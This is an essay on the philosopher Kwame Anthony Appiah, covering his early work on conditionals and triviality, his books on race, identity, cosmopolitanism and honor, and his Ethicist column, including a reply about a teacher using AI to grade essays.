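# Kwame Anthony Appiah: from Cambridge philosophy to "The Ethicist" and questions about AI

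## Education, university posts and early work on conditional sentences

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah teaches philosophy and law at New York University. He was born in London in 1954 to a Ghanaian father and an English mother, grew up in Ghana and England, and studied at Cambridge. He has worked at American universities since 1981. Most readers know him for his books on race, identity, cosmopolitanism and honor, or for "The Ethicist", the advice column he has written for *The New York Times Magazine* since 2015. His first two books are on the philosophy of language, a more technical field, and the first is largely about the word "if".

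Appiah spent his early childhood in Kumasi, the capital of the Asante region of Ghana, and went to boarding schools in England from about the age of eight. In 1972 he entered Clare College, Cambridge, to read medical sciences. He recalled in *Kwame Anthony Appiah*, an interview with Clifford Sosis, that he liked biochemistry but not human dissection, and by the end of the first year he had asked to switch to philosophy. He took a first-class degree in 1975 and returned to Ghana with no plans. The philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, then chair of the philosophy department at the University of Ghana, hired him as a teaching assistant. Appiah spent the year explaining Descartes's evil demon to hundreds of first-year students, shouting over the ceiling fans, and the experience made him want to be a philosophy professor.

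He returned to Cambridge in 1976 and worked on a doctorate under D. H. Mellor, one of his favorite teachers. The writing stalled until he got an account on a mainframe computer, which ended his sessions after a few hours unless he worked in the middle of the night. Cambridge awarded him the PhD in 1982 for a thesis titled "Conditions for Conditionals".

By then he had left for the United States. Appiah's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates his first post, an assistant professorship in philosophy and Afro-American studies at Yale, to July 1981. He taught at Cornell from 1986 to 1989 and at Duke from January 1990. In July 1991 he moved to Harvard, where he stayed for eleven years. He was at Princeton from July 2002 until January 2014, when he took up his present post in New York.

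### The trouble with "if"

Appiah said in a dialogue with Robert Boynton on philosophy, race and sex that "philosophy of language was the thing" at Cambridge when he was a student. The main dispute was whether a theory of meaning should be based on truth or on assertion. Cambridge also had a tradition of work on probability, and Appiah's thesis combined the two subjects in a problem that is easy to state but surprisingly hard to solve.

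An indicative conditional is an ordinary "if A, then C" sentence about what is the case, such as "if it rained last night, the river flooded". Logic textbooks usually treat it as equivalent to "not A, or C". On that reading, which logicians call the material conditional, the sentence is false when it rained and the river did not flood, and true in every other case. The reading is simple, and it makes the truth of the whole depend only on the truth of the parts. Some numbers show what is wrong with it. Suppose a person who has just woken up divides her confidence like this:

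| | River flooded | River did not flood |
|---|---|---|
| It rained | 2% | 8% |
| It did not rain | 1% | 89% |

She gives rain a probability, P(A), of 0.1, and rain together with a flood a probability, P(A and C), of 0.02. "Not A, or C" is true in three of the four cells, whose probabilities total 0.92, so on the textbook reading she should be 92% confident that if it rained, the river flooded. Hardly anyone would agree. If we suppose that it rained, the probability of a flood is only 0.02 divided by 0.1, or 20%. This is the conditional probability, written P(C|A), and people seem to go by it. Almost all of the 92% comes from her belief that the night was dry, which is no reason to think that rain would have brought a flood.

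The American philosopher Ernest Adams had proposed that the assertibility of a conditional, meaning the degree to which a speaker's beliefs entitle them to assert it, follows P(C|A). Appiah made this proposal the center of his theory. In *Truth and triviality* (1985), a chapter of the book that grew out of the thesis, he states the rule that "if A, C" is assertible just when the probability of C given A is high. It follows that the textbook reading is wrong, as is any other reading on which the truth of the conditional depends only on the truth of its two parts. Any such reading counts the sentence as true in certain cells of the table, and no selection from 2, 8, 1 and 89 adds up to 20.

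This does not yet show that conditionals lack truth conditions, the circumstances that would make them true. Appiah notes that "I believe that it rained" clearly has truth conditions, even though its truth does not depend on whether it rained. Perhaps "if" works in a similarly indirect way. An ordinary sentence is assertible when it is probably true. Conditionals would follow the same rule if each expressed a proposition whose probability always equaled P(C|A). Robert Stalnaker had introduced conditional propositions in this way in *Probability and Conditionals* (1970).

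### Lewis's proof and what Appiah took from it

David Lewis was the first to prove that there can be no such proposition, as Dorothy Edgington (1986) recounts in a survey. His triviality result, published in 1976, takes only a few lines. Lewis assumes that the supposed proposition, A→C, has a probability equal to P(C|A) in every reasonable state of belief that leaves A possible. When a person learns something and revises her confidence to match, her new state of belief is also reasonable, so the equation must hold there too.

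Let her learn that the river flooded. She is now certain of C, and therefore certain of C given A:

P(A→C | C) = P(C | A and C) = 1

Let her learn instead that it did not flood:

P(A→C | not C) = P(C | A and not C) = 0

Her confidence in A→C before she learned either thing has to be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each discovery was:

P(A→C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C)

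By assumption, P(A→C) also equals P(C|A). So P(C|A) equals P(C), and supposing that it rained would then make no difference to how likely a flood is. In the table above, 20% would have to equal 3%. The assumption holds only for states of belief too trivial to describe anyone, which gives the result its name.

If a conditional states a proposition, its probability cannot in general equal the corresponding conditional probability. Edgington reports that Stalnaker and Lewis gave up the equation and kept the idea that a conditional states a proposition. Lewis returned to the textbook reading. Adams kept the equation and denied that conditionals state propositions. Appiah sided with Adams and concluded that indicative conditionals do not have truth conditions.

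He also looked for evidence in ordinary speech. He reasoned that if conditionals had truth conditions, they should behave normally when speakers join them to other sentences with words like "and" and "or", and he collected cases where they do not. But people do sometimes understand one conditional inside another ("if the vase broke if you touched it, it was badly made"), so philosophers who, like him, deny that conditionals have truth conditions need to explain what such compounds mean.

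### Starting from belief

Appiah argues that a person who understands a sentence that has no truth conditions knows which state of mind it expresses. This is the more ambitious part of his project, and *Assertion and Conditionals* (1985) builds up to it in three parts, on belief, meaning, and finally "if".

The account of belief is functionalist, meaning that it identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. A belief that it is raining is, roughly, the state that rain tends to produce and that leads people who want to stay dry to pick up umbrellas. Appiah developed this account with a modified form of decision theory, the mathematical study of how degrees of belief and desire combine in choice, and allowed for people not being perfectly rational. In his account of meaning, knowing what an assertion means is knowing the belief it expresses. Most beliefs have truth conditions, so most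 sentences do too. A conditional, "if A, then C", expresses a different kind of state, a readiness to have a certain degree of confidence in C on learning A. Our waking sleeper is in such a state before she opens the curtains. If she sees wet pavements and no other clue, her confidence in a flood should rise from 3% to 20%.

In *Indicative conditionals* (1985), the chapter that opens the last part, Appiah distinguishes two jobs that conditional beliefs do. We use indicatives to change our minds and subjunctives, such as "if I were to take the bridge, I would be late", to decide what to do. He uses puzzles called Newcomb problems, in which an act is a sign of an outcome but does not cause it, to argue that the two jobs require different beliefs. If smoking were harmless, and a single gene gave people both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer, learning that a stranger smoked should make you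 more confident that the stranger would fall ill. But it would be silly to give up smoking for that reason, since quitting would not change your genes.

Explaining language in terms of belief can seem circular. Donald Davidson and Michael Dummett, two of the most influential philosophers of language of the time, held that we cannot make fine distinctions among a person's thoughts without first understanding that person's speech. If they are right, Appiah is using beliefs to explain meanings when he needs the meanings to identify the beliefs. In the chapter *Assertion* (1985), he begins his reply by accepting some of what Davidson claims. That seems a fair reply as far as it goes, because a theory may need speech as evidence for what people believe without needing it to define belief.

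In *Logic without truth*, Appiah (1985) argues that conditionals need a logic even if they have no truth conditions, because they appear in both good and bad arguments and a theory of argument has to be able to tell which is which. The standard definition of validity doesn't cover sentences that are never true or false, since it calls an argument valid when its premises cannot be true and its conclusion false. Appiah instead uses Adams's substitute, on which good reasoning leads from probable premises to probable conclusions. The familiar pattern "if A, C; A; therefore C" meets this standard. When P(A) and P(C|A) are both 95%, for example, A and C together have a probability of about 90%, so C is at least that likely. The reverse pattern does not meet it, as in "if the river flooded, the road is wet; the road is wet; therefore the river flooded". Both premises may be nearly certain while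 a flood remains very unlikely, since drizzle also wets roads.

The inference from "either it did not rain or the river flooded" to "if it rained, the river flooded" also fails Adams's test, though it is valid on the textbook reading. The sleeper gives the premise a probability of 92% and the conclusion 20%.

Appiah did not think the theory was complete. The book's *Epilogue* (1985) lists what is missing, including an account of subjunctives and of speech acts other than assertion. Appiah also tells the reader that "it is your theory also", apart from some technical precision and no doubt some errors, because everyone explains other people's actions by their beliefs and desires every day.

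### Objections

Frank Jackson (1979), in *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals*, proposed a rival theory that accepts Adams's observation but keeps the textbook reading. He held that "if A, C" is true in just the cases where "not A, or C" is true, and that a speaker who uses "if" also signals that their confidence in "not A, or C" would survive learning that A. If the sleeper learned that it had rained, her confidence in "not A, or C" would drop from 92% to 20%, so she should not use the conditional. Jackson can therefore explain what people will and will not say as well as Adams can. The difficulty is that, on his theory, the sleeper ought to think it very probably *true* that if it rained, the river flooded, and merely improper to say so. Appiah argued against Lewis's and Jackson's defenses of the textbook reading in a series of articles between 1982 and 1984, and Carol Slater (1985)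 wrote a master's thesis on the exchange, *Conversation and Conditionals Again*.

V. H. Dudman, by contrast, criticised Adams's rule itself, using one of Appiah's own examples. An urn, B, holds 999,999 white balls and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, z, from an urn that may or may not be B. Appiah held that we ought to assent to "if z is from urn B, z is not black", because a black ball is so unlikely. In *Appiah on 'If'*, Dudman reported trying the case on dozens of fellow Australians, mostly students, all of whom refused. They would grant that z was "almost certainly" not black, but they insisted that the unqualified conditional fails to account for the black ball, and that adding a billion times as many white ones would not help. Dudman concluded that Appiah had devised a counterexample to his own theory.

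Appiah had supported his verdict with a comparison. He would happily say "if I walk on my stairs I will not fall through them", even though termites might conceivably have eaten the wood. Dudman rejects the comparison on grammatical grounds, arguing that "I walk on my stairs" is not about the future when it stands alone, so the conditional has no antecedent that could have a probability. He also gives examples to which probability does not seem to apply, such as someone who looks into a plainly empty room and says "if Her Majesty is in this room she's invisible". In his view, "if" announces a hypothesis, often as a premise in a compressed argument.

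The urn example probably does less damage to the theory of "if" than Dudman supposed. In a companion piece, *Probability and Assertion*, Dudman makes the same complaint about plain statements, using a lottery. People will not flatly assert that a ticket has lost, however large the lottery, so their reluctance is not specific to conditionals. Someone who knew that z came from urn B would presumably also hesitate to say "z is not black", and for the same reason. Adams and Appiah could then keep their main idea, that supposing A supports asserting "if A, C" in the way that knowing A supports asserting C, and admit that high probability alone does not justify either kind of assertion. That would still be a real concession, because Appiah had tied assertion to high probability across the whole of language, and his account of meaning relies on the link. The link has some value, since people do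 say flatly that a staircase is sound without being certain of it. But it is hard to explain by probability alone why people hold back when they know there is a black ball in the urn, but not when they merely imagine a termite in the stairs.

Dudman agreed with Appiah about truth conditions, but thought Appiah's long argument through probability theory might prove the point without explaining it. Appiah continued the discussion in a 1987 article, "'If' Again". The wider dispute continues. Justin Khoo and Matthew Mandelkern (2018) begin from the triviality proofs of Lewis and Allan Gibbard, which still seem to show that no "if" could have all the properties speakers intuitively think it has.

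### The argument with Dummett

In his second book, *For Truth in Semantics*, Appiah (1986) says he learned to distinguish assertibility conditions from justification conditions from a small blackboard in the Cambridge rooms of his tutor Philip Pettit, which listed abbreviations for both and for truth conditions. Michael Dummett did not separate the two, holding that a sentence is assertible when the speaker has evidence that justifies asserting it, whereas Appiah thought assertibility depends on what the speaker believes, with or without good evidence. This difference explains how he could base one book on assertibility and then write another attacking theories of meaning based on it.

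The target is semantic anti-realism, Dummett's view that meaning should be explained by what would justify asserting a sentence rather than by what would make it true. Dummett motivated the view with a well-known example about Jones, a man who died without ever having faced danger. If the meaning of "Jones was brave" lies in its truth conditions, then understanding the sentence requires grasping a condition that nobody could ever detect. Dummett objected that our use of language could never show that we had grasped such a condition. He traced the trouble to bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, and wanted to rebuild the theory of meaning on assertibility.

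Appiah argues that the complaint about undetectable truth rests on a misunderstanding of what makes a theory verifiable and of the role truth conditions play in it. Unlike many of Dummett's critics, who scorned verification, he sympathizes with the demand that theories be testable, and he holds that a theory based on truth can meet it. He thinks one acceptable version of the demand is that every property we have a word for should be verifiable in *some* objects. That would be enough in Jones's case, because we can recognize bravery in people who do meet danger, and we need no special access to Jones to know what the word means. Appiah offers this version as an opinion, without arguing for it. Since he thinks the complaint fails, he sets bivalence aside, as it becomes an issue only if truth-based theories go beyond what can be verified.

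Appiah makes two arguments against Dummett's proposal to base theories of meaning on assertibility instead of truth. The first is that if theories based on truth go beyond what anyone can verify, as Dummett complains, then theories based on assertibility do too, so the complaint would also defeat Dummett's own proposal. The second is that assertibility theories have false consequences about what sentences mean. Appiah argues this first against a version suggested by Crispin Wright, whom he calls Dummett's "stoutest lieutenant", and then against any such theory. Dummett's model was mathematics, where it is plausible that a statement is true only if a proof is available. Appiah also finds some form of anti-realism plausible in mathematics, but thinks it a misleading guide to talk about rivers and people.

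Wright classed the mild verificationism that Appiah accepts as a weak form of anti-realism, which would make their quarrel partly one about a label. Appiah doubts the classification but says his argument holds either way, because the mild doctrine does not threaten truth-based theories. He seems right about that, though the two sides may have been closer than the book's polemical tone suggests.

### The appointment at Yale

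When these books came out, Appiah was already working on race. A Cambridge friend, the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr., had gone back to Yale and invited him over, and Appiah sat in on courses in the new master's program in African-American studies, as he told the magazine *Afropean*. Yale then gave him a job that was half in that field. He said in the interview with Sosis that he had to work out what a philosopher could usefully add to it, and that he noticed analytic philosophers had written little about race and not much of substance about racism. His abandoned medical course helped him think about race, he said, "not because it is a biological concept but because it isn't."

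For several years Appiah wrote both about conditionals and about African literature and race. The earliest article in his *Curriculum Vitae*, from the winter of 1981, criticizes structuralist readings of African fiction, and the next is about conditionals. *Assertion and Conditionals* came out in 1985, and that autumn *Critical Inquiry* published his essay "The Uncompleted Argument: Du Bois and the Illusion of Race", a step toward *In My Father's House* (1992).

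## The books on race, identity, cosmopolitanism and honor

### Race and the dispute over Du Bois

In 1897 W. E. B. Du Bois, the African-American sociologist and historian, gave an address, "The Conservation of Races", at the first meeting of the American Negro Academy. He wanted a definition of race that did not depend on skin, hair or skull measurements. Kimberly Ann Harris's *W. E. B. Du Bois's "Conservation of Races"* (2019) describes the rivals he had in mind, such as the anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who sorted humanity into five physical types. Du Bois proposed that a race is a "vast family" of people, generally of common blood and language and always of common history, traditions and impulses, who strive together for certain ideals. He counted eight races, including the Slavs, the English, and the Negroes of Africa and America.

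Appiah (1985), in *The Uncompleted Argument*, went through this list and asked which item could tell us who belongs to which race. Language cannot, since the people Du Bois called Negroes speak hundreds of languages. Impulses and ideals cannot either, because we have to know who a group's members are before we can find out what they strive for. Defining a race by its shared history is circular. A farmer in fourteenth-century West Africa and a clerk in Boston in 1897 lived through none of the same events, and their lives belong to one racial history only if both men already belong to one race. That left only ancestry, and Appiah concluded that Du Bois had kept the biological idea he meant to replace. Ancestry alone is not enough either, because it does not explain why Du Bois's African forebears determined his race and his Dutch ones did not.

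*In My Father's House* (1992) extended the argument to Africa. The founders of Pan-Africanism, the movement for the unity of African peoples and their descendants abroad, had assumed that a shared race gave Africans a shared character. Appiah answered that Africans have no common race, language or traditional culture, and recalled how foreign Botswana had seemed to him after Asante. He thought Africans had plenty of common problems to unite them without what he called "a bogus basis for solidarity".

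The philosopher Lucius Outlaw defended Du Bois in a series of papers in the 1990s. He objected that Appiah had tested the items on Du Bois's list one at a time, when Du Bois meant them to work as a cluster. No single feature has to pick out a race if enough of them together do. Outlaw also thought that races are partly natural and partly social, so he accepted descent as one of the items. The cluster reading is a good answer to the complaint that no item is enough by itself, but a weaker answer to the charge of circularity, because shared history cannot add anything to the cluster until we have some other way of saying whose history it is.

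In *Appiah's Uncompleted Argument*, Paul C. Taylor (2000) credits Appiah with making race a respectable subject for English-language philosophy, but defends Du Bois's belief that races are real. Taylor argues that races can be real in the way that money is, through what people do. A "common history" can then mean that many people have had similar histories. If a society picks people out by their looks and ancestry and treats them alike, they share that treatment whether or not anyone has first defined their race. If the Boston clerk and a porter in Atlanta are both turned away from the same kinds of hotel, they have a common history in this sense, and defining their race by it is not circular.

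That reading suits Du Bois's later work best. In *Dusk of Dawn* (1940), he called color a mere "badge" and said the real bond was a "social heritage of slavery", discrimination and insult. Appiah himself moved partway toward that reading. In *Race, Culture, Identity*, his Tanner Lectures of October 1994, he admitted difficulties in his earlier argument, credited Outlaw with prompting him to reconsider it, and set out to build a better version of what Du Bois was after.

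### Racial identities without races

Those lectures share their title with Appiah's essay in *Color Conscious* (1996), a book he wrote with the political theorist Amy Gutmann. They begin with two accounts of word meaning from the philosophy of language. On the first, meaning depends on what people believe, so races exist if something in the world fits a good number of the central beliefs about them. On the second, meaning depends on what causes people to use the word. The chemist Humphry Davy knew nothing of protons, and later chemists defined acids as proton donors, but we still say he was talking about acids because they caused him to use the word.

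On the first approach, Appiah looked at what educated people from Thomas Jefferson to the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold had believed about race. By Arnold's day most of them accepted racialism, the belief that humanity divides into a few races, each with inherited traits, including moral and literary ones, that its members share with each other but with no other race. Arnold explained English literature as a mixture of Saxon steadiness and Celtic sentiment. No human groups fit this description of races. Appiah quotes an estimate that two randomly chosen people differ in about 0.2% of their genetic material, and that 85% of this variation occurs within any local group and only 6% between races. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards later pointed out that it is still possible to infer ancestry, since many small genetic differences can be very informative together. But racialism requires skin color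 to go with traits like courage or literary talent, and inferring someone's ancestry doesn't show that it does.

The second approach offers two candidates for what "race" refers to, but neither matches the groups that Americans call races. One is populations that mostly breed among themselves, but then the Amish might count as a race and black Americans would not. The other is groups with similar skin, hair and features, which would leave out large numbers of Americans of mixed descent and would interest few biologists.

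Appiah argues that racial identity does exist. People apply a label such as "black" to others by rough criteria, and some of those who bear the label shape their plans and actions by it. The label comes from a history of belief in an inherited essence, but people can keep using it after they drop the belief. This account also explains "passing", in which a person performs a different identity from the one others would assign if they knew the person's ancestry. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall lectured on Du Bois at Harvard in 1994 and influenced Appiah's revision. Hall's lectures, published as *The Fateful Triangle*, raise the problem of the biological trace that remains when people start to define race by history. Appiah's definition at least includes this trace, as a false belief with real effects.

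He also worried about how racial identities affect the people who hold them. These identities come with what he calls scripts, ideas about how a proper member of the group lives. He understood why black Americans had replaced a script of self-hatred with one of pride, and would choose Black Power over Uncle Tom, but he would "like not to have to choose". Identities can "go imperial", crowding out other parts of a person's life, such as being a gardener, a parent or a lover of Wagner.

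Now that Appiah has admitted this much, I think most of his metaphysical dispute with Taylor comes down to whether to call the labeled groups races. Their practical disagreement is more serious. Trujillo stresses in *What Race Terms Do* that for Du Bois, calling oneself an "American Negro" was also a commitment to fight for equality in fact as well as in law. People who need a name to organize under may reasonably accept a tight script. Appiah anticipated the complaint that an academic with a steady job can safely play with identity, and replied that he owed his fellow citizens respect but not pretended agreement. This reply defends his right to make the argument but doesn't show that a looser identity would help people who still face discrimination.

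### Mill and the making of a life

*The Ethics of Identity* (2005) places these worries in a wider account of living well. It starts from individuality, John Stuart Mill's ideal of a life shaped by a person's own choices. Appiah had worked on the same themes in his 2001 Cambridge lectures, *The State and the Shaping of Identity*. He argues there that our duties to others rule out some lives, and our bodies and circumstances rule out more. He, for example, was too short for professional basketball and born into the wrong family to be a Yoruba chief. Many possible lives remain, and unless one of them is best for each of us, somebody has to choose. A liberal thinks the choice belongs to the person whose life it is.

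How well a life goes therefore depends a good deal on the aims of the person living it. Friends may advise someone who is making a worse life than she could, but neither they nor the state may force her into a better one, so long as she does her duty to others. Appiah takes Mill's phrase "plan of life" to mean a set of organizing aims that can change, and contrasts it with the plans of heroines in popular novels who intend to have a rich husband by thirty.

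Appiah regards social identities, such as being a woman, a man, a Jew, an American or a doctor, as tools for making a life. On his account, a social identity needs a label and some agreement about whom it fits. Some of the people it fits must take it to heart, feeling pride when another member succeeds or helping a stranger because of it, and others must sometimes treat people differently because of the label. Some liberals want the state to ignore identities, and others want it to recognize them officially. Appiah's first inclination was for the state to treat identities the way the American government treats religion, which is to establish no religion and let people practice their own.

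A society can give people bad tools for shaping their lives. Appiah discusses Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who devotes himself to the dignity of service. Appiah argues that even this life can have individuality, since Mill did not require people to be eccentric. But Stevens gave his best years to an employer who sympathized with the Nazis, and he judged his own success by standards that suited that employer. If a life is measured partly by aims absorbed from an unequal society, the measure may understate the harm that society does. Appiah can reply that a person's aims are only part of the measure, and that Stevens was mistaken about facts that mattered to him. This seems right about Stevens, but it is less helpful in the case of someone who knows all the facts and has learned to want very little.

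*The Lies That Bind* (2018), which grew out of Appiah's 2016 Reith Lectures for the BBC, extends his earlier argument about race to creed, country, class and culture. He argues that in each case people suppose some inner essence makes members of a group alike. Appiah had already used the term "folk races" in a 2006 paper for groups that people define by properties inherited from parents and shared by all normal members. In that paper he drew on the psychologist Susan Gelman, who studies how readily children think in terms of essences.

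Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek showed in a 2012 paper how language encourages the habit. They gave four-year-olds and adults a picture book about an invented group, the Zarpies, who varied in sex, age and race. Some participants heard general statements, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard the same things about a single Zarpie. Those who heard the general statements were more likely to conclude that Zarpies are born with their traits.

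Appiah illustrates nationality with the story of the novelist Italo Svevo, who lived in Trieste and went from Austro-Hungarian subject to Italian citizen when the border moved. The change affected everyone in the city, though it did not depend on any hidden Italian nature. People organize their lives around such labels, using them to judge whom to trust, what to be proud of and what others expect of them.

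Class fits the theory least well. A poor family's position depends on wages, property and schooling, and would persist even if everyone stopped believing in essences. Appiah had conceded something similar about race in 1994, writing that racial identities could persist without such beliefs as long as people kept applying the labels and living by them. Mistakes about essences may therefore explain the origins of many identities, and why people think them natural, better than they explain why those identities last.

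### Cosmopolitanism and the drowning child

If people share no essence with their own group, they may wonder why its members should matter more to them than strangers do. Appiah answers this in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), which won the Council on Foreign Relations' Arthur Ross Book Award. He defines cosmopolitanism by two commitments. The first is that we have obligations to all people, including those who are neither our relatives nor our fellow citizens. The second is that we should take an interest in the particular lives people lead and respect the different ways they choose to live.

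Concern for every person and respect for difference can conflict. Some communities cut the genitals of girls, and many of the women in them value the practice. Concern for every girl seems to require opposing it, while respect for difference is a reason for caution. Appiah gives no formula for resolving such conflicts, but he does not always give the two commitments equal weight. He holds that cultures matter because they matter to people, so a custom has no claim to be protected against the people it harms. He puts his hope in conversation across differences, which need not end in agreement. People can often agree about what to do without agreeing why, and attitudes often change because people get used to one another. Argument plays a smaller part than philosophers expect. A critic may fairly say that this works slowly, and that girls at risk now cannot wait for attitudes to change.

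The other pressing question is how much we owe to strangers. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Anyone would agree that you should wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer explained this by the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies however far away the person in need is and however many others could help. A comfortable person should therefore keep giving to famine relief until giving more would cause about as much suffering as it relieves.

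Appiah agrees that you should rescue the child from the pond, but he rejects Singer's principle. We can be far more certain about the rescue than about any general rule that explains it, and a weaker rule explains it equally well. He suggests that if you are the person best placed to prevent something terrible, and can do so without giving up much, you should. This rule requires you to save the child but not to give away most of what you own. Singer's principle may not even require the rescue, because if selling your suit would pay to save two children elsewhere, strict comparison seems to favor letting this one drown.

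Appiah argues that everyone is entitled to have their basic needs met, and that each of us must do a fair share toward this but need not do everything. He thinks we may still give special weight to our families, friends and projects. He also wants would-be donors to ask why people are poor, since bad government and unfair trade can undo what charity achieves.

Singer took up the idea of a fair share in *The Life You Can Save* (2009). Suppose ten children are in the pond and ten adults are on the bank, and several of the adults walk away. You have pulled out one child, your fair share, but it would be monstrous to stop while others drown within reach. Appiah's rule about emergencies can cover this case, because you are well placed to save another child with little sacrifice. But Singer's side can reply that each further rescue also requires little, whether you wade in or donate money, and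 that many small sacrifices add up to the demanding life Appiah wanted to avoid. He needs a limit on the total, and "fair share" does not provide one when most people are not doing theirs. I find his objection to Singer's principle convincing, but it still leaves the affluent owing much more than most of them give.

### Honor and moral revolutions

*The Honor Code* (2010) follows from Appiah's doubts about how far argument changes behavior. By an honor code, he means the shared rules by which a group grants or withdraws respect. He noticed that the moral objections to dueling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery were well known long before these practices ended. He argues that each ended when it came to seem dishonorable.

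Dueling shows the mechanism most plainly, since honor was its whole purpose. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel as prime minister in 1829, though the law and the church had long condemned the practice. Within a generation, dueling had nearly disappeared in Britain. Appiah argues that as tradesmen took it up, it stopped distinguishing gentlemen and began to look ridiculous. Two centuries earlier, Francis Bacon had predicted that this would happen.

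Footbinding is the better test, because so many families practiced it and it ended so fast. For centuries, Chinese families broke and wrapped young girls' feet to keep them small, and regarded the result as a sign of respectability and a condition of a good marriage. Chinese critics had called it cruel since at least the thirteenth century. The Kangxi emperor banned it in the 1660s and gave up within a few years. Yet in Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to practically none by 1919, according to figures that the political scientist Gerry Mackie took from Sidney Gamble's field survey.

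Appiah's explanation starts with the educated elite. Missionaries founded a society against footbinding in the 1870s, and Chinese reformers followed. In 1898 one of them, Kang Youwei, told the emperor that foreigners ridiculed China for the practice. China had just lost a war to Japan, and its scholars now measured their country against others. Footbinding, which used to bring families honor, had become a source of national shame.

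This explanation fits the timing of the reformers' campaign. It less clearly explains what happened in villages, and there are at least two serious rival explanations. Mackie treats footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. Even if every family disliked the practice, none could stop alone without ruining its daughter's prospects. Reformers solved this problem by forming associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, the others had good reason to follow, which accounts for the practice's sudden collapse. Honor can fit into this account as the reason the first families signed.

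Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates make a more direct challenge in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly rural women. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting still at work such as spinning cotton, and that it declined as factory-made yarn and cloth destroyed the value of that work. If they are right, village mothers were responding to a change in what their daughters could earn, and few of them needed to know what foreigners thought. Appiah's account predicts that binding declined first among educated people with foreign contacts, while Bossen and Gates's predicts that lost handwork mattered most where factory goods arrived. Both patterns may be present, since shame may have motivated the reformers while economic change influenced much of the countryside. In that case, Appiah's account would explain well why the campaign began but only partly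 why it succeeded.

Slavery raises a similar problem. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished slavery when it was no longer profitable, but Seymour Drescher later showed that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Drescher's finding is compatible with Appiah's suggestion that British workers, who lived by manual labor, came to feel that slavery insulted labor itself. But the abolitionists also made moral arguments constantly, enslaved people in Haiti and Jamaica rose in revolt, and ending slavery in the United States took a civil war. Honor was at most one of several causes of abolition.

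The theory also doesn't explain why honor codes change. Honor sustained dueling and footbinding while they lasted, so it cannot explain their end until we know why the code changed. Sometimes it may have changed because moral criticism had finally reached people whose respect mattered. Appiah can accept this, since he claimed only that moral arguments had not been enough, not that they were useless.

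His latest book, *Captive Gods* (2025), traces how thinkers such as Émile Durkheim and Max Weber developed the social sciences partly by trying to explain religion.

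## The Ethicist column and its questions about AI

"The Ethicist" first appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* in 1999, and none of its first three writers was a philosopher. Randy Cohen, who had written comedy for David Letterman's television show, answered readers' moral questions until 2011. The reporter Ariel Kaminer took over for about a year, and then the essayist Chuck Klosterman wrote the column until early 2015. The magazine next tried a panel. Appiah recounts on his website that for a few months he recorded a weekly podcast with the novelist Amy Bloom and the legal scholar Kenji Yoshino, in which they discussed readers' letters.

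After that, Appiah wrote the column alone. His curriculum vitae gives September 30, 2015 as the starting date, and by the middle of 2026 he had written more than 500 columns, usually one a week. The Italian magazine *Internazionale* was still publishing new translations of them that October. Its selection from the spring of 2026 includes letters about going to work with a cold, whether a husband has a say in an unplanned pregnancy, and pretending to like a friend's paintings. Appiah answered that the final decision about the pregnancy is the wife's. He advised against buying the paintings out of kindness, because false praise could deprive the friend of the feedback she needed to decide sensibly about her future.

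### From letter to verdict

The column had taken up AI by May 24, 2024, when Appiah (2024), in *Can I Use A.I. to Grade My Students' Papers?*, replied to a junior-high-school English teacher whose department had assigned an argumentative essay. The students signed a contract promising not to use AI, and their parents agreed to monitor them at home, but many students used it anyway. Some of the teacher's colleagues were using an AI platform that graded the essays within minutes and gave students comments before they handed in a final version. The teacher thought this was hypocritical but felt tempted, because grading was tedious and took many hours. The teacher asked whether it was wrong to forbid students to use AI and then let AI grade their work.

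The charge of hypocrisy depends on the two uses being alike, so Appiah begins with the purpose of each task. Students write essays to get better at writing and thinking, which takes practice. The teacher, who already knows how to grade, doesn't need the practice. The purpose of grading is to help the students, which the software can do only if it judges their work reliably and explains how to improve it. Appiah notes in the software's favor that it does not get tired and may not be influenced by the expectations that affect teachers who grade by hand. He also points out that the teacher's letter raised the worry about hypocrisy but didn't mention whether the platform's assessments were any good.

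Appiah says the teacher may use the platform if it does a decent job, but should look over the annotated essays, check that the comments seem right and note problems to raise in class. He says the time saved should go to teaching that only a person can do. He concludes that there is no hypocrisy in using AI in a way that serves students well while forbidding them to use it in a way that serves them badly.

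That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it deals less fully with the teacher's own reason for grading by hand, that a student who makes an effort deserves a teacher's undivided attention. If this is an obligation, better comments from software would not meet it. Appiah's requirement that the teacher review the essays would partly meet it, but a teacher can check the software only by staying good at grading, which may be hard after several years of letting the software grade first.

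### *Experiments in Ethics* and the trouble with puzzles

In *Experiments in Ethics* (2008), published seven years before he took on the column, Appiah questions how much we can learn from moral puzzles and considers what psychology can teach moral philosophy. The book grew out of lectures he gave at Bryn Mawr College in 2005.

In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% stopped to help, compared with 10% of those running late. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris took such results as evidence that people lack stable traits like kindness. Appiah agreed that circumstances affect us more than we suppose, but did not think this made the virtues useless as ideals. Someone who wants to be kind can learn from the experiment, for instance by leaving more time between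 appointments.

Other experiments concern intuitions, the immediate judgments about cases that philosophers use to test their theories. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. 72% of people chose the certain result when the researchers described the results as lives saved, but only 22% did when they described the same results as deaths. If a change of wording can change so many people's choices, their reaction to one version of a puzzle is weak evidence about what is right.

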